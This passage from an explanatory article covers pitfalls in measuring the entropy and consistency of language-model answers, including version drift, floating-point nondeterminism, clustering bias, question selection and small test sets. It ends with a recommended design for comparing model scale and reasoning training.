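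Mixing models in this way usually raises measured entropy. Suppose one model always answers A and another always answers B. If the first supplies eight of ten samples and the second supplies two, the discrete entropy is 0.50 nats, even though neither model changes its answer. If the second supplies all ten, the entropy is zero, but the measurement is of the wrong model. An update halfway through an experiment could have the same effects.

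Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting all the samples for a question close together in time, recording the model named in each response, and using dated version names. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra's default version under an undated name, so a paper that gives only this name may not identify the exact version it tested.

Old results can also become impossible to check when a provider retires a model. OpenAI announced that it would shut down several chat and coding versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 in July and August 2026. Researchers who didn't save the original answers could no longer recluster them or draw new samples from the same models.

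### Rounding errors and different hosts

A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said this setting never guaranteed identical outputs. One cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, because it rounds 1,000.4 down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds up to 1,001.

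Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the model's calculations. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal probabilities, and the rest of the response then differs too. A long chain of thought has more points at which this can happen, so at temperature zero a reasoning model may look less consistent than a model that answers directly. At temperature 1, ordinary sampling probably accounts for most of the variation.

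Open-weight models are also harder to compare because any company can host them. A host may store the parameters at lower precision to save memory, format the prompt differently, allow shorter responses or use another default temperature. A lower temperature would reduce entropy, while lower precision could raise or lower it. Two studies of nominally the same model can therefore disagree even if both were done correctly. Researchers can avoid most of these differences by running the published weights on their own computers, or at least by using one named host throughout.

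### Clustering and the choice of questions

Some biases come from the researchers' choices. A clustering model may split long answers more readily than short ones, because long answers contain more details that other answers might omit. If ten answers mean the same thing, wrongly separating one raises the measured entropy from zero to 0.33 nats, and separating two into their own clusters raises it to 0.64 nats.

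This penalises models that write at length. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, for instance, tends to give detailed, formatted responses. Asking every model for a short final answer in a fixed format reduces the problem, but some models may follow that instruction better than others.

The choice of questions can also favour one model over another. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly every time and split evenly between one right and one wrong answer on the other 40. Each model's average entropy is 0.28 nats. A researcher then asks the first model every question once and keeps only the roughly 20 questions it gets wrong.

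All 20 questions are ones on which the first model varies, so its average entropy rises to 0.69 nats. If the second model's uncertainty is unrelated to the first's, the second model varies on only about eight of the 20, and its average stays at 0.28 nats. The first model now appears two and a half times as variable as the second. *Humanity's First Exam* has a milder version of this problem because it kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. This selection is likely to count most against newer models that share the earlier models' weaknesses.

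### Disagreement between models

Some studies use the entropy formula to measure how much different models disagree with each other, but this disagreement isn't evidence about confabulation. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) asked 34 models 169 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once on its own and once with a written report of relevant evidence, which was the same for all the models. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the 34 answers.

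The median entropy fell from 0.48 nats without the report to 0.13 with it, which is the entropy when 33 of 34 models agree. The average share of models that answered correctly rose from 74% to 81%. On 11 questions, however, the models agreed more even though the most common answer was wrong.

One answer per model can't show whether any of the models would answer differently if asked again. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test has the same limit. In the table, two models answer the same question many times.

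| Model 1's answers | Model 2's answers | Average entropy of each model | Entropy of all answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always B | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| Half A, half B | Half A, half B | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |

Pooling the answers gives the same entropy in both rows. In the first row, both models are perfectly consistent, and at least one is consistently wrong. In the second, both models vary, and the answers don't depend on which model the user chooses. Pooled entropy also depends on which models are included. The group of 34 had seven Qwen models, and adding more related models that make the same errors would lower the entropy even if no model became more reliable.

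### Too few questions

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured variation within each model's answers. The researchers tested three reasoning models and GPT-4o on 94 radiology cases with images, each with five possible diagnoses, and collected 20 answers per case. All the models ran at temperature 1 because the reasoning models allowed no other value.

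The table shows accuracy on the first answer and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among the repeated answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The ranges cover tests with 5 to 20 answers per case. The last column shows how well entropy identified cases where the most common answer was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa | AUROC of entropy, with 95% interval |
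|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.79–0.80 | 0.78 (0.67–0.89) |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.73–0.75 | 0.76 (0.65–0.86) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.73–0.76 | 0.67 (0.57–0.78) |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.77–0.79 | 0.58 (0.46–0.69) |

GPT-4o was the least accurate model, but its answers were the second most consistent, slightly ahead of those from GPT-5 and Claude. Its entropy was also the least useful for finding errors, with an interval that includes chance.

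We can't conclude from this comparison that reasoning training makes answers less consistent, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their reasoning. Gemini, the most consistent model, was also trained to reason. The models had to interpret medical images, so some of the variation may come from how they read the images. The kappa values also differ by only a few hundredths.

Han and colleagues avoided several of the problems described above. They recorded dated model versions, used the same temperature for every model, and needed no clustering model because each answer was a letter. They set GPT-5 and Gemini to high effort and turned on Claude's thinking mode, though these settings may not be equivalent.

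Its main weakness for ranking models is that it has only 94 cases. Gemini got seven more cases right than GPT-5 on the first try. If the two sets of cases were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would run from about −5.5 to 20.4 percentage points. Because both models were tested on the same cases, a paired analysis could narrow this interval somewhat. Collecting more answers to each case would not help much, since 1,880 answers still cover only those 94 cases.

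The number of questions a study needs depends on how much the difference between two models varies from one question to the next. Suppose that difference in entropy has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The 95% interval around the average difference is then:

± 1.96 × 0.5/√n

With 94 questions, this is ±0.10 nats. Narrowing it to ±0.05 takes about 400 questions, and ±0.025 takes about 1,500.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *When Models Hesitate*. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions, such as listing three colours in a particular format. They sampled five answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7 and calculated the entropy of the final answers, which they call answer instability.

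Its AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.71 to 0.88), but the intervals overlap. GPT-4o's interval is especially wide because the model made only about 14 errors. More accurate models need larger tests to produce enough errors for a precise estimate.

Arana and colleagues also found that their measure performed about as well as semantic entropy. But they formed the semantic clusters by matching numbers or letters, or by whether the response followed the instruction. This makes the two measures nearly identical by design, so the result doesn't show that clustering by meaning is unnecessary for open-ended answers.

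Their count of repeated errors is more informative. When all five answers agreed, 40 of 421 were wrong, compared with 61 of 99 when at least one differed. About 40% of the errors therefore had zero entropy. At most two or three of those 40 errors can have come from the formatting instructions, because entropy detected errors there with an AUROC of 0.96. The remaining tasks produced about 71 errors, so in more than half of them the models gave the same wrong answer all five times.

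These figures aren't comparable with the radiology results, even for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both studies. The two studies used different questions, temperatures and numbers of samples.

### A better comparison

To study scale, researchers can run several sizes of one open-weight model family on the same hardware and software. They should start with the versions that have only been pretrained, because companies don't always give every size the same further training. Yao and colleagues, for example, classed Qwen3 32B as having both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but Qwen3 14B as having only fine-tuning. Comparing the finished models would mix the effect of size with that of reinforcement learning.

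Testing the same model with reasoning on and off shows the effect of reasoning before an answer. Some commercial models allow this, including GPT-6.1 Terra and, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 at high effort or below. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra do not allow reasoning to be turned off. Prompting a model not to reason is a poor substitute, since Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 still reasoned at medium effort or above when asked to answer without deliberating. OpenAI fixes Terra's temperature at 1 when reasoning is on, so researchers also have to set it to 1 when reasoning is off.

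To measure the effect of reasoning training, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it. Ideally, they would do the training themselves and also train a second copy of the model to answer the same questions directly, without reasoning first. If both copies improve equally, the improvement is more likely to come from practice on the questions than from learning to reason.

Researchers could also test the trained model with its reasoning suppressed. If its answers are still more consistent than they were before training, the training has changed the distribution of direct answers. If they are more consistent only when the model reasons, the gain comes mostly from the chain of thought.

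| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models of several sizes from one family | The effect of scale in that family, including any increase in training data | The effect of reasoning, or whether other families behave the same way |
| One model with reasoning on and off | The effect of reasoning before an answer | The effect of reasoning training |
| One model before and after reasoning training | The effect of that training method on that model | The effect of scale or of other training methods |
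| Commercial models from several companies | How the products differed when tested | Whether scale or reasoning training caused the difference |

The rest of the method can be the same for all four comparisons. Each question should have one correct answer, and the researchers should choose the questions without looking at how the tested models perform. They should collect the same number of final answers from every model, each from a new chain of thought if the model reasons. Ten or twenty samples may miss rare meanings, so a correction for unseen answers is also worth reporting.

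One clustering model should then group all the answers by meaning. A person who doesn't know which model wrote the answers should check a random set of pairs from each model, including long and short answers. If the clustering model wrongly separates 10% of pairs with the same meaning for one model and 2% for another, a small difference in their entropy is weak evidence that the models differ.

The researchers should count refusals separately and exclude them from the entropy calculation. They should report each model's accuracy, guess rate and entropy together, along with how many of its errors stayed the same across samples.

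Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two models by bootstrapping, which means drawing questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until they have a new set of the original size. They recalculate the difference on that set, then repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. Each time a question is drawn, all of both models' sampled answers to it must be included, because treating the samples as independent would make the interval too narrow.

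A ranking of commercial models can still help someone choose a product if it gives the date, exact version, effort setting and host. Researchers can ask the same small set of questions at the start and end of the test to check whether the service changed. They should sample each question several times at both points, because one changed answer could be ordinary variation rather than an update.
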